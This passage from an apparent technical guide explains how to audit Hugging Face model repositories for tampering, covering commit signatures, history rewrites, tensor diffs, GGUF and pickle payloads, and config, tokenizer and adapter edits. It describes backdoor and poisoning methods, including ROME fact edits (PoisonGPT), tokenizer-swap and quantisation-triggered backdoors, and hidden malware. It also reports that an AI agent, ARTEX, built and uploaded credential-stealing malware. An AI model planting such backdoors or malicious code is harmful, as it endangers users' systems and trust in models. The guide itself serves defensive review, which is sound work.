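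| Documentation | 10.7% | 4 | about 65% |
| Code | 0.7% | 4 | about 4% |
| Other | 13.8% | 19 | about 18% |

The reported share of models with changes to weights, 32.8%, is probably a mistake. The percentages for the five kinds of file add up to exactly 100%, which shares of models should not do, because one model can have changes to several kinds of file. Dividing the 524,419 changes by the average of 12 per affected model gives about 43,700 models, or 84%.

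Such a high share suggests that they, too, counted first uploads. If so, a model whose author uploaded twelve shards once and never changed them would count as twelve changes. The figure for code is more useful because few models had any change to a code file. A late edit to a Python file is therefore unusual, and it is also easy to read.

The study's finding that most changes to weights are undeclared is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared the 524,419 changes with the 3,471 models that have a version number in their names, and treated the difference as undeclared. A change would count as undeclared even if it had a clear commit message. The abstract also says that names and documentation don't reflect 40.87% of weight changes, but in the results that figure is the share of all changes that affected weights. The study shows that model authors rarely use version numbers, which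 doesn't mean they conceal what they change.

Both datasets are old. The Hub now has more than five times as many models as it did in early 2024, and safetensors has largely replaced the .bin files that dominated the 2023 counts.

### How much an unexplained change proves

Suppose a reviewer picks a repository at random and finds an unexplained change to its weights. The probability that the repository is malicious depends on how common malicious repositories are and how often benign ones have such changes.

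One large scan found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389. We use that count here and assume that all five have an unexplained change to their weights. We also assume that 20% of honest repositories have one, since the studies above don't provide the real rate.

```
honest repositories               3,273,389 − 5       = 3,273,384
honest, with such a change        0.20 × 3,273,384    ≈   654,677
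malicious, with such a change     1.00 × 5            =         5

P(malicious | change)             5 / (5 + 654,677)   ≈ 0.0000076
```

Before reading the commit history, the probability that the repository is malicious is about 1.5 in a million. The change is five times as common among malicious repositories as among honest ones, so finding it raises the probability to about 8 in a million, or 1 in 131,000, which is still very low.

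Other assumptions give different answers:

| Malicious repositories | Honest repositories with an unexplained change | Probability of malice, given such a change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1 in 131,000 |
| 5 | 2% | 1 in 13,100 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 in 660 |
| 500 | 20% | 1 in 1,310 |

The last row matters because the five are only the repositories that the scan could detect, and the true number could be much higher. However, assuming that every malicious repository has an unexplained change overstates how well the check works, because an intruder can write a plausible explanation, and a repository that was malicious from its first commit may never change.

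A second, rarer signal helps far more. Suppose the new weights also don't match a checksum on the author's website, and that this is true of all five malicious repositories and of 1 in 10,000 honest ones with an unexplained change. That leaves five malicious repositories and about 65 honest ones, whose authors would have forgotten to update the checksum. The probability that such a repository is malicious therefore rises to 7%.

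Multiplying signals in this way is valid only if they are independent. An unfamiliar author, a terse message and a late date often occur together when a new employee fixes an old model, so they should count as little more than one signal.

The calculation applies to a random repository. Attackers probably prefer popular models, so the starting probability would be higher for those, but they also have more frequent ordinary changes. A reviewer doesn't need to be nearly certain before acting. Staying on the earlier commit and asking the author about the change take very little effort, so both make sense even at odds of thousands to one against tampering, but a public accusation does not.

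### Author names and GPG signatures

Git hosts check who may push commits to a repository, but git doesn't check the author name inside each commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anyone can use Elon Musk's email address to make a commit as him, and GitHub will link it to his profile. The commit also doesn't record which account pushed it. A familiar name, including a well-known bot's, is therefore weak evidence that a commit is genuine.

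Signatures address this problem. The Hub supports GPG (GNU Privacy Guard), a program that signs data with a private key so that others can check the signature with the matching public key. It works as follows:

1. The author generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and uploads the public one to their Hugging Face account. The email address on the key must match the account's verified address.
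2. The author makes a commit with `git commit -S`. GPG signs the text of the commit, including the hashes of its tree and parent, and git stores the signature in the commit.
3. The Hub checks the signature against the keys on the account and displays the result.

| Status on the Hub | Meaning | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The signature matches a known key | Someone with the private key signed this commit |
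| Unverified | The commit has a signature that the Hub could not verify | Very little, since a missing key is as possible as a forgery |
| No status | The commit has no signature | Nothing, since this is the normal case |

Even a "Verified" badge doesn't prove that the account's owner made the commit. A thief who controls the whole account may be able to add their own key and sign with it. GitHub signs edits made in a browser with its own key, not the author's, so the badge on those edits shows only that somebody was logged in.

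Few authors sign their commits. In August 2022, Jiang and colleagues counted 132 repositories with signed commits out of 63,182, and only two verified organisations had any. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) covers commits made in 2023 to models with at least five commits and no access restrictions. About 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (0.06%) were signed, and the Hub could verify only 296 of those, or about one in 6,800 of all commits. The first study counted repositories and the second counted commits, so they don't show whether signing became more common.

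Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that, on registries where signing was optional, maintainers who had signed once were about 40 times more likely to sign again. Signing is so rare on the Hub that 40 times the usual rate is still only a few per cent. A single unsigned commit is therefore no cause for alarm unless the author had signed every earlier one.

Outsiders generally cannot verify these signatures offline. The command `git verify-commit` needs the author's public key, and the Hub doesn't publish its users' keys, whereas GitHub provides each user's keys at a predictable address. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that the command gave different results from the website for this reason. The reply was that the Hub had no feature for publishing keys and no date for adding one. Schorlemmer and colleagues searched public key servers but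 found few of the keys, and Hugging Face's engineers declined to give them access.

A reviewer therefore has to trust the Hub's own signature check, which is no help if an intruder has compromised the Hub. If the author also publishes the key elsewhere, however, the reviewer can import it into GPG and run `git verify-commit` on their own machine.

Without the public key, git can still print the identifier of the key behind each signature:

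```
git log --format='%h %G? %GK %an'
```

A commit signed with a different key from the one used for all the author's earlier commits is worth investigating. A matching key identifier doesn't prove that the author signed the commit, because a forger can copy the identifier into a signature that the reviewer can't check.

A history can also mix signed and unsigned commits. Suppose an intruder replaces the weights in an unsigned commit, and the real author then signs a commit that corrects a typo in the model card. The signature covers the hash of the whole tree, including the altered weights, but the author has looked only at the typo. As Schorlemmer and colleagues note, a signed commit provides assurance only about its own changes, so the reviewer needs to check the signature status of the commit that last changed the weights.

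### Rewritten history

A repository's owner can point the main branch at a different series of commits. The history page then shows the new series as if it had always been there.

Squashing combines many commits into one. The `super_squash_history` function in the Hub's Python library replaces a branch's whole history with a single commit containing the current files. This is a reasonable way to tidy up after a script has made thousands of commits. The new commit's title starts with "Super-squash branch" unless the user writes another message. Afterwards, every file has the same date, so a reader can't tell from the dates which files were replaced after release.

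Force-pushing (`git push --force`) overwrites a branch with a history from the user's computer. People often do this to remove a password or a huge file committed by accident. An intruder could use it to drop an incriminating commit, or to put an altered file into a commit with the release date. Jiang and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate the history to hide what they have done. A force-push is harder to spot than a squash, because the result can look like a normal history with many small commits.

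Deleting a repository and recreating it under the same name also starts a new history and removes the old discussions. The call `api.model_info("OWNER/MODEL").created_at` returns the repository's creation date, and a date well after the model's release needs an explanation. If the original account no longer exists and the host lets someone else register its name, the new repository may have the same address but a different owner.

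A commit hash that the reviewer saved earlier exposes all of these changes, because altering the past changes every later hash. In an up-to-date clone, this command tests whether the saved commit is still part of the main branch's history:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor SAVED_HASH origin/main; echo $?
```

A result of 0 means main still leads back to the saved commit and nothing before that commit has changed. A result of 1 means the clone contains the commit but main no longer leads back to it. In a fresh clone, git will usually report an error instead, because it downloads only commits that a branch or tag still leads to. The reviewer should check that the saved hash came from main, since a hash from an unmerged pull request would also fail this test.

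Keeping the old clone is better still. After a force-push, `git fetch` prints "forced update" beside the branch's name. The old commits are still on the reviewer's disk, and tagging the last one with `git tag reviewed SAVED_HASH` stops git from eventually deleting them. The reviewer can compare the old pointer files with the new ones to see which shards changed, even though the author's repository no longer shows the earlier version.

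A rewritten history doesn't always mean different files. If an author squashes the history and changes nothing else, the tree hash stays the same. The reviewer can print it for the old and new commits:

```
git rev-parse SAVED_HASH^{tree}
git rev-parse origin/main^{tree}
```

If the two tree hashes match, the files are identical and only the commit history has changed. Saving the tree hash along with the commit hash allows this comparison even without the old clone.

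A reviewer who didn't save a commit hash may still find an old one elsewhere. A colleague's download cache has folders named after commits, and evaluation logs or scripts may contain a pinned revision. The repository sometimes still has old commits too, because rewriting `main` doesn't rewrite tags, other branches or pull requests. `git ls-remote` lists these, and fetching an old pull request, for example with `git fetch origin refs/pr/1`, also fetches the commits it was based on. If no old hashes or commits survive, a carefully rewritten history can look exactly like an original one.

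## Comparing two versions of the weights

When a commit replaces a weights file, the repository page shows only a new SHA-256 hash and perhaps a new size, the two values in the pointer file. The commit could have changed one number in the weights or all of them. To find out, the reviewer has to download both versions and compare them tensor by tensor, but can skip shards whose hash is unchanged.

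```
hf download OWNER/MODEL FILE --revision OLD_HASH --local-dir old
hf download OWNER/MODEL FILE --revision NEW_HASH --local-dir new
```

The reviewer should first check both files against the SHA-256 hashes in their pointers, since the download command doesn't check them. After a history rewrite, the old version may exist only in a copy somebody kept.

### The safetensors header

A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is JSON text, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves, according to Docs.rs' *safetensors 0.2.8*, the documentation for an early version of the format's library. An article on the Japanese site Zenn reads the header of SmolLM-135M, a small language model, with a few lines of Python. The header is 30,368 bytes long, and its first tensor is:

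```
"model.embed_tokens.weight":
    {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [49152, 576], "data_offsets": [0, 113246208]}
```

The F32 format uses four bytes per number, so the tensor should take up 49,152 × 576 × 4 = 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the offsets.

Reading a header doesn't run any code from the file or require downloading the whole file. The function `get_safetensors_metadata` in the Hub's Python library fetches only the headers of a given revision, so a reviewer can compare the names, shapes and number formats in two revisions of a 595 GB model within minutes. *weight-inspect*, a small third-party tool on GitHub, compares the headers of local files. It also computes a "structural hash" from the headers alone, so two files with the same hash can still have completely different weights.

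The header may also contain a free-text entry called `__metadata__`. Editing this text changes the file's hash but none of the tensors. Moving a tensor from one shard to another also changes the hashes of both shards without changing any tensor's values.

Reading headers with Hugging Face's own library is safer than using a homemade script. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if a header lists the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects the file, Python's JSON parser keeps the last entry, and a popular parser for the Go language keeps the first. A script that uses Python's parser could therefore compare different tensors from the ones another program loads.

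### Comparing tensor by tensor

This script matches the tensors in two files by name and hashes each one. For any that differ, it measures the difference:

```
import hashlib, torch
from safetensors import safe_open

def sha(t):
    return hashlib.sha256(t.flatten().view(torch.uint8).numpy()).hexdigest()

with safe_open("old/FILE", framework="pt") as a, \
     safe_open("new/FILE", framework="pt") as b:
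    old, new = set(a.keys()), set(b.keys())
    print("in one version only:", old ^ new)
    for name in sorted(old & new):
        x, y = a.get_tensor(name), b.get_tensor(name)
        if x.shape != y.shape:
            print(name, "shape", tuple(x.shape), tuple(y.shape))
        elif x.dtype != y.dtype or sha(x) != sha(y):
            w = x.double()
            d = y.double() - w
            size = (d.norm() / w.norm()).item()
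            top = "-"
            if d.dim() == 2:
                top = (torch.linalg.matrix_norm(d, 2) / d.norm()).item()
            print(name, x.dtype, y.dtype, size, top)
```

It loads one pair of tensors at a time, so it works on models much larger than the computer's memory. If the author has split the weights into different shards, the reviewer can use each revision's model.safetensors.index.json to find which file holds a given tensor.

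The first number the script prints, `size`, is the size of the difference relative to the original. It equals ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖, where W is the original matrix, W′ is the new version, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The second number, `top`, measures how close the difference is to a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its singular values are the sizes of those pieces. The script divides the largest singular value of the difference by the size of the whole difference, so a result of 1 means the difference has rank one.

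For example, suppose that a model contains a 3 × 3 matrix and somebody edits it:

```
        original W           new W′              difference D
       4    1    2       4.2  1.1  2.2        0.2  0.1  0.2
       2    5    1       2.4  5.2  1.4        0.4  0.2  0.4
       1    2    5       1.4  2.2  5.4        0.4  0.2  0.4

‖W‖ = √81 = 9       ‖D‖ = √0.81 = 0.9       size = 0.9 / 9 = 0.10
```

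All nine numbers have changed, by 10% overall. But the last two rows of D are each exactly twice the first, so D has rank one and `top` is 1. Rounding would have changed the nine numbers by small, unrelated amounts and would usually have left D with three independent rows.

The contrast is much greater in a real model. If every number in a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix changes by an independent random amount, `top` should be about 1/√4,096 + 1/√16,384, or 0.023. `top` is more useful than the exact rank because saving a matrix in a 16-bit format after a rank-one edit adds a little rounding error to every number, which can raise the exact rank to its maximum but leaves `top` close to 1.

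Two kinds of tensor need separate treatment. The first kind contains infinities or NaN ("not a number"), which safetensors files allow and which can make the calculation fail. If the old version had none, their appearance in the new one is worth investigating. The second kind packs several low-precision weights into each stored integer, as some models do. For instance, a trillion-parameter model that fits in 600 GB uses fewer than five bits per parameter. The hashes still work on packed tensors, but the reviewer has to unpack the weights for `size` and `top` to be meaningful.

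### Reading the result

| What differs | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor, although the file hashes differ | Someone re-split the files or edited the metadata | Compare the headers; in GGUF files, also look for extra bytes at the end |
| Every tensor, by rounding only | Conversion to another number format | Repeat the conversion and look for an exact match |
| One or a few matrices, with `top` near 1 | A local edit, such as a changed fact | Ask the author what the edit was for |
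| Many matrices, each by a low-rank amount | A merged adapter, which is a small add-on from cheap fine-tuning | Look for a separate release of the adapter |
| All tensors, substantially and without a simple structure | Retraining | Look for an announcement and new benchmark scores |
| Names or shapes | A larger vocabulary or a new architecture | Check that config.json changed to match |
| Scattered numbers in one tensor | Corruption or hidden data | Download the file again, then ask the author |

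Rounding and light fine-tuning can both change weights very little, so a small difference doesn't establish that a change is only rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so converting from F32 to BF16 normally changes each weight by at most 0.4%. For F16, the other common 16-bit format, the limit is 0.05%. Converting from either format to F32 doesn't change the values.

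A stricter test is to convert the old tensor `x` to the number format of the new tensor `y` and check for an exact match, with `torch.equal(x.to(y.dtype), y)`. If the result is True for every tensor, the conversion explains the whole difference. If both versions have the same number format, rounding can explain the difference only if someone converted the weights to a coarser format and back.

### GGUF files and unread bytes

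A GGUF file has its contents in this order, according to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification:

1. The four letters "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata, including the tokenizer and the chat template.
3. A list of tensors, with the name, dimensions, number format and starting position of each.
4. Zero bytes that pad the file to a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value.
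5. The tensor data.

The list gives the start of each tensor but not its end, which software works out from the dimensions and the number format. No field gives the total length of the data, so extra bytes after the last tensor don't contradict anything in the file. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio never read them. In November 2026, Düzgün found Windows malware that attackers had put in this space (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

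Safetensors once had the same weakness. In their audit of March 2023, Dahlgren and colleagues could append a second file, such as a ZIP archive or a model in another format, to a safetensors file, and it still loaded as valid. One program might then load a harmless model from the file while another loaded a malicious one. Hugging Face changed the library so that loading fails if a file has extra data at the end. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* explains that the tensors must now account for every byte of the data block.

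For a GGUF file, the reviewer can make the equivalent check with the `gguf` Python package:

```
import os
from gguf import GGUFReader
tensors = GGUFReader("FILE.gguf").tensors
end = max(int(t.data_offset) + int(t.n_bytes) for t in tensors)
print(os.path.getsize("FILE.gguf") - end)
```

The result is the number of bytes after the last tensor. It should be less than the alignment, so normally at most 31. An attacker can also hide data in the weights themselves. According to Düzgün, the 2021 study EvilModel wrote malware into their low-order bits, where it could pass for rounding error.

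To compare the tensors in two GGUF files, the reviewer can use *llama-gguf-hash*, a tool that comes with llama.cpp. It hashes each tensor separately and then all of them together, so an author can correct the metadata without changing these hashes. By default it uses xxHash, which is fast but offers no protection against deliberate tampering, so a security check needs the `--sha256` option. A match shows that the weights are the same, but the tool doesn't hash the rest of the file, so the reviewer still has to check it for problems such as a poisoned chat template or a program added at the end.

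### Older pickle files

Many older repositories have weights in files ending in .bin, .pt, .pth or .ckpt. Most of these use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a model file with a few added instructions that would delete the user's files when it is loaded. A reviewer who loads both versions to compare them could therefore run malicious code hidden in either one.

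The first bytes of a file are usually a more reliable guide to its format than its name. Casey and colleagues identified a plain pickle file by its first byte, 80 in hexadecimal, and a ZIP archive by the letters "PK" followed by the bytes 03 and 04. PyTorch, the most common library for training models, now saves its files as ZIP archives.

Because the weights are stored in a ZIP archive, the reviewer can compare two versions without loading the model by unpacking both archives and hashing each file. In each archive, `data.pkl` holds the pickle instructions, and the `data` folder holds the numbers, with one file for each block. If `data.pkl` has changed, the reviewer can run `python -m pickletools data.pkl` to print its instructions without executing them. A weights file normally needs instructions only to rebuild tensors and collect them in a dictionary, so a call to a function such as `exec`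 or `os.system` is a clear warning.

To measure how far the numbers differ, the reviewer has to load them. A current version of PyTorch with `weights_only=True` restricts what the pickle can do, and an isolated machine limits the damage if that fails. Converting the file to safetensors first doesn't avoid the risk, because the converter also has to load the pickle. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded pickles without restrictions, and the fix was to add a warning and ask the user to confirm. The tensors in a converted file, such as one from the Hub's automated pull requests, should match those in the old file exactly unless the number format changed.

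### PoisonGPT and the detection of edits

A change to a single matrix deserves attention because it can alter a fact that a model states. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* with GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first landed on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it to the Hub under the name EleuterAI, without the "h", and Hugging Face disabled the repository after they made the experiment public. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Huynh later said that more coordination could have been useful.

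They made the change with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that adds a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. In GPT-J, that weight matrix has 4,096 × 16,384 entries, or 67 million of the model's 6 billion weights. A reviewer comparing the copy with EleutherAI's original would have found that one tensor differed, with `top` close to 1, and the rest matched.

Benchmarks were much less informative. The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence about benchmarks in general, since ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon landing and Huynh and Hardouin report no other test. Their company, Mithril Security, was also promoting a tool for proving where models come from. Still, a general benchmark could plausibly miss one false fact, because few if any of its questions would depend on that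 fact.

A later paper, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), tested whether edits can be detected from a model's behaviour, without the original weights. It covers two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and four editing methods. A simple classifier used the model's internal state at the end of a prompt and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens to predict whether the fact in the prompt had been edited. ROME made the model unusually confident about edited facts, which also made the internal states for those facts easy to separate from the rest. The effects of two other methods, MEND and MALMEN, were subtler. The classifier needs a list of facts to test, so it would have helped with PoisonGPT only if that list had included the moon landing.

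In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked from the edited weights alone. They made hundreds of single edits with ROME and trained part of the model to name the new answer, such as "Yuri Gagarin", when given only the edited matrix. They also tried to undo edits. After an edit, the new answer tends to dominate the largest rank-one pieces of the matrix, so they removed up to 15 of those pieces and checked whether the old answer came back.

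| Model | New answer identified from the matrix | Old answer restored | New answer still given after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The results are weaker for the newer models. The restoration figures also somewhat overstate what a reviewer could achieve, because they use the number of removed pieces that worked best for each model, and a reviewer couldn't determine that number without knowing the old answers. Identifying the new answer could be more useful in practice. A tensor comparison shows which matrix someone edited, and this method could then suggest what the edit was about, although it requires training on sample edits to the same model.

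Youssef and colleagues also found a way to tell edited weights from unedited ones. They removed between 0 and 15 pieces from a matrix, had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages each time, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited weights. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 with edited weights and 1.36 with unedited weights. These averages don't give a false-alarm rate, which a reviewer would need before using the method on thousands of models. When the original weights are available, subtracting them from the weights being checked is simpler and far more sensitive.

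Even an exact comparison shows only where the weights changed, not what the change does. Editing methods are normally used to correct outdated facts. An author who uses ROME to update the name of Germany's chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz produces the same kind of rank-one difference as someone who inserts a lie. The author's explanation can help distinguish a correction from a lie, as can testing both versions on related prompts.

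### Converted and quantised copies

Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory. In Q4_0, a simple GGUF format, each block of 32 weights shares one 16-bit scale, and each weight becomes a 4-bit number that software multiplies by the scale. This shrinks the block from 64 bytes in BF16 to 18 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. As with the smaller versions of Kimi K2.6, the copy's hash can never match the original's. Under the GGUF specification, whoever makes the file should record such differences, and there are metadata fields for the author, the source repository and the person who quantised the model. However, the file's maker can write anything in these fields.

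The best check is to repeat the conversion from the author's files. For a GGUF copy made with llama.cpp, the steps are:

1. Find out which commit of the original the converter used, which version of llama.cpp, and which quantisation format.
2. Download that commit and check its hashes.
3. Convert and quantise it with the same version of the software. For some models the conversion script runs remote code from the repository, so an isolated machine is advisable.
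4. Compare the tensor hashes of the two GGUF files.

```
python convert_hf_to_gguf.py original/ --outtype bf16 --outfile full.gguf
./llama-quantize full.gguf rebuilt.gguf Q4_0
./llama-gguf-hash --sha256 rebuilt.gguf | sed 's/rebuilt.gguf//' > a.txt
./llama-gguf-hash --sha256 copy.gguf    | sed 's/copy.gguf//'    > b.txt
diff a.txt b.txt
```

The `sed` commands remove the file names, which would otherwise make every line differ. If `diff` prints nothing, the weights in the copy match those produced from the author's files. Whole-file hashes are less useful here because they would also differ if the two files had different names or descriptions in their metadata.

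Conversion to simple formats such as Q4_0 depends only on the original weights and the software, so repeating it with the same software version should give the same result. However, a different processor or compiler can occasionally round a number the other way, which would change a tensor's hash. Many converters use an importance matrix, a file of statistics about which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. Llama.cpp records the file's name in the metadata under `quantize.imatrix.file`, but the reviewer needs the file itself to repeat the conversion. Other converters choose a different precision for each tensor and don't publish all their settings.

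If an exact rebuild isn't possible, the reviewer can still compare the values by using the `gguf` package to convert the quantised tensors back to floating-point numbers. The reviewer should compare these with the tensors in `full.gguf` from the commands above, not with those in the author's safetensors files, because converting safetensors to GGUF renames tensors and, for Llama models, reorders the rows of some matrices.

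Every quantised tensor will differ from the original. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution, 4-bit rounding in Q4_0 gives a `size` of roughly 8%. The reviewer can quantise full.gguf in the same format to see how much each tensor normally differs, then look for tensors in the copy that differ by much more.

A small edit could disappear in an average like this, but `top` can still reveal it. If rounding errors behave like independent noise, their largest rank-one piece in a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix is about 2.3% of their total size. If the total rounding error is 8% of the size of the original matrix, that piece is about 0.2%, so a rank-one edit several times larger than 0.2% should stand out. Real rounding errors aren't perfectly independent, so it is safer to compare `top` with its value in the reviewer's own quantised version. If an attacker spread a change evenly across many matrices,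 the change would be much harder to detect.

A successful rebuild doesn't show that the quantised model behaves like the original. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, created models that seemed harmless at full precision but wrote insecure code or inserted chosen content once a user quantised them with common methods. The same group extended the attack to GGUF formats in 2025. In these cases the harmful behaviour comes from the original weights, so an honest converter would produce a harmful copy, and a reviewer who repeated the conversion would get an exact match. Tests of the full-precision model wouldn't reveal the problem either. Anyone who plans to run a quantised model should therefore test it in the format they will use.

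## Comparing configuration files, chat templates and loading code

A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, because small text files determine what the model reads, how it picks its words and which Python code runs alongside it. A reviewer can compare these files line by line. In a clone without the weights, this command prints every line that differs between two revisions:

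```
git diff OLD_HASH NEW_HASH
```

Software sometimes saves the entries of a JSON file in a new order, which fills the diff with lines that mean the same as before. Sorting both versions first removes them:

```
diff <(git show OLD_HASH:config.json | jq -S .) \
     <(git show NEW_HASH:config.json | jq -S .)
```

Some tokenizer files are so large that git stores only a pointer, so the reviewer has to download both versions and compare those.

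| File | Ordinary edit and its effect | Edit that needs an explanation and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | A new Transformers version number: no effect | A new `auto_map` entry: Python files run if the user allows remote code |
| Python files | A renamed function call, to suit a newer library: the code works again | A network connection or a call to another program: it runs with the user's own permissions |
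| generation_config.json | A second end-of-text token: the model stops where it should | A bias for or against certain words: the model favours or avoids them |
| Tokenizer files | A missing special token: software treats a marker as one unit | Two words swap numbers: the model reads one where the user typed the other |
| adapter_config.json | The base model's Hub name in place of a path on the author's disk: other people can load the adapter | A base model from another account: the adapter runs on different weights |
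| Chat template | A fix for empty messages: fewer errors | A condition on the user's wording: some conversations get extra instructions |

### config.json and Python files

Most of config.json consists of numbers that have to fit the weights. Changing the number of layers usually makes the model fail or produce nonsense, so an attacker gains little from it. The `auto_map` entry matters more, because it tells Transformers which Python files to use:

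```
"auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_example.ExampleConfig",
    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"
}
```

If the user has allowed remote code, Transformers imports these files before it reads any weights. A value can also begin with the name of another repository and two hyphens, in which case the code comes from there and the reviewer has a second history to check. The tokenizer and processor settings can contain the same entry, so it is best to search all the JSON files:

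```
git grep -n auto_map NEW_HASH -- '*.json'
```

An author has a good reason to add `auto_map` if Transformers doesn't support the model's architecture yet, but the entry has no obvious purpose for a standard architecture such as Llama.

That alone would have been enough reason to question two fake models that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's findings, reports that a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned on November 24. Its config.json pointed to Python files that stole credentials, and two of the files had "evil" in their names. The code collected environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, and any access token for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on the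 Hub, so the traffic went to a site that a model server would contact anyway.

The attacker also put the code into two pickle files and tried to run commands through the chat template. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and Transformers blocks the template commands because it renders templates in a sandbox. Only the `auto_map` route would have worked on an up-to-date machine, and only with the user's permission.

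JFrog concluded that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security, had built and uploaded the model. The code ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. Both locations set up to receive stolen data were empty, so JFrog knew of no real victims.

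Code review is harder when the names are less helpful. Model code mostly imports PyTorch, Transformers and mathematical functions, so a search for other abilities is a reasonable start:

```
git grep -nwE 'subprocess|socket|requests|urllib|exec|eval|base64|environ' \
    NEW_HASH -- '*.py'
```

The search will also find harmless lines, because PyTorch code uses `eval()` to switch a model out of training mode and image processors often download pictures. The search can miss code that assembles a function's name from pieces, so the reviewer should read every changed Python file in full, without importing it, because importing a file runs its code.

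Comparing a repository's files can't show what a loader will run if it downloads other code, because the downloaded code can change without a commit. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for finding personal information in text. The repository contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the model card and a file called loader.py, which installed a program for stealing data on Windows machines. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the loader got its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could switch to different malware without editing the repository. A user who had pinned the commit would have run the same loader each time, but it could have installed different malware. The repository reached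 about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated both numbers.

A configuration file can cause harm even when the repository contains no malicious Python file. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ziqi Ding and colleagues (2025) studied configuration files on the Hub that could trigger unwanted operations on files, websites or repositories. Their detector uses a language model to examine each configuration file together with the code that reads it, because a path or web address is harmless until code acts on it. It flagged thousands of repositories and files as suspicious, though a flagged file is not necessarily an attack. Datasets carry a similar risk. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that exploited a remote-code loader and a template in the dataset's configuration, according to SANS Internet Storm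 Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

### Generation, tokenizer and adapter settings

These settings don't normally run code, but they can change a model's answers.

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and then choosing among those with high scores. In generation_config.json, `temperature` and `top_p` control how varied the choices are, and authors adjust them often. The entries `suppress_tokens` and `sequence_bias` single out particular tokens, so there should be a reason for setting them. At a temperature of 1, a bias of 5 on a single-token word multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, which would raise a 1% chance of coming next to 60%. Some software that runs models ignores some entries in this file, so the reviewer should test the edit in the software that will run the model.

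The tokenizer's vocabulary gives each token a number. With made-up numbers, a swap of two words would look like this in a diff:

```
-    "approve": 14212,
+    "approve": 9021,
-    "reject": 9021,
+    "reject": 14212,
```

When the user types "approve", the model now receives "reject". If the model repeats the word in its answer, the tokenizer reverses the swap and the user sees "approve", so the conversation can look normal even though the model is acting on the opposite instruction. These four lines are easy to miss in a file with over 100,000 entries unless the reviewer compares it with the old version.

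In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023), Yujin Huang and colleagues planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only with certain inputs, by changing a tokenizer's dictionary. They demonstrated the attack on nine language models and three kinds of language task, without any further training. The models were small by current standards, but the method doesn't depend on model size, because the tokenizer processes the text before the model receives it.

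A tokenizer.json file can also contain replacement rules. A rule in the `normalizer` section changes the user's text before the model processes it, and a rule in the `decoder` section changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Most of these rules handle spaces or accents. A rule that replaces a whole word or a web address has no ordinary purpose.

Adapters, the small add-ons from fine-tuning, have a settings file of their own. For LoRA, the most common type, loading software calculates each adapted matrix as:

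```
W + (lora_alpha / r) × B × A
```

A LoRA adapter changes a matrix W in the base model to W + (`lora_alpha` / `r`) × BA, where B and A are two small matrices from the adapter, and `r` and `lora_alpha` are numbers in adapter_config.json. If somebody raises `lora_alpha` from 32 to 64 without changing `r`, the adapter has twice as much effect, but the hash of its weights file stays the same. adapter_config.json also names the base model. If somebody changes that name from the original developer's account to an unfamiliar one, the software can download entirely different weights, which would not appear in the adapter's own history. The `revision` entry can pin the base model to a specific version, but authors usually leave it empty.

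### Chat templates

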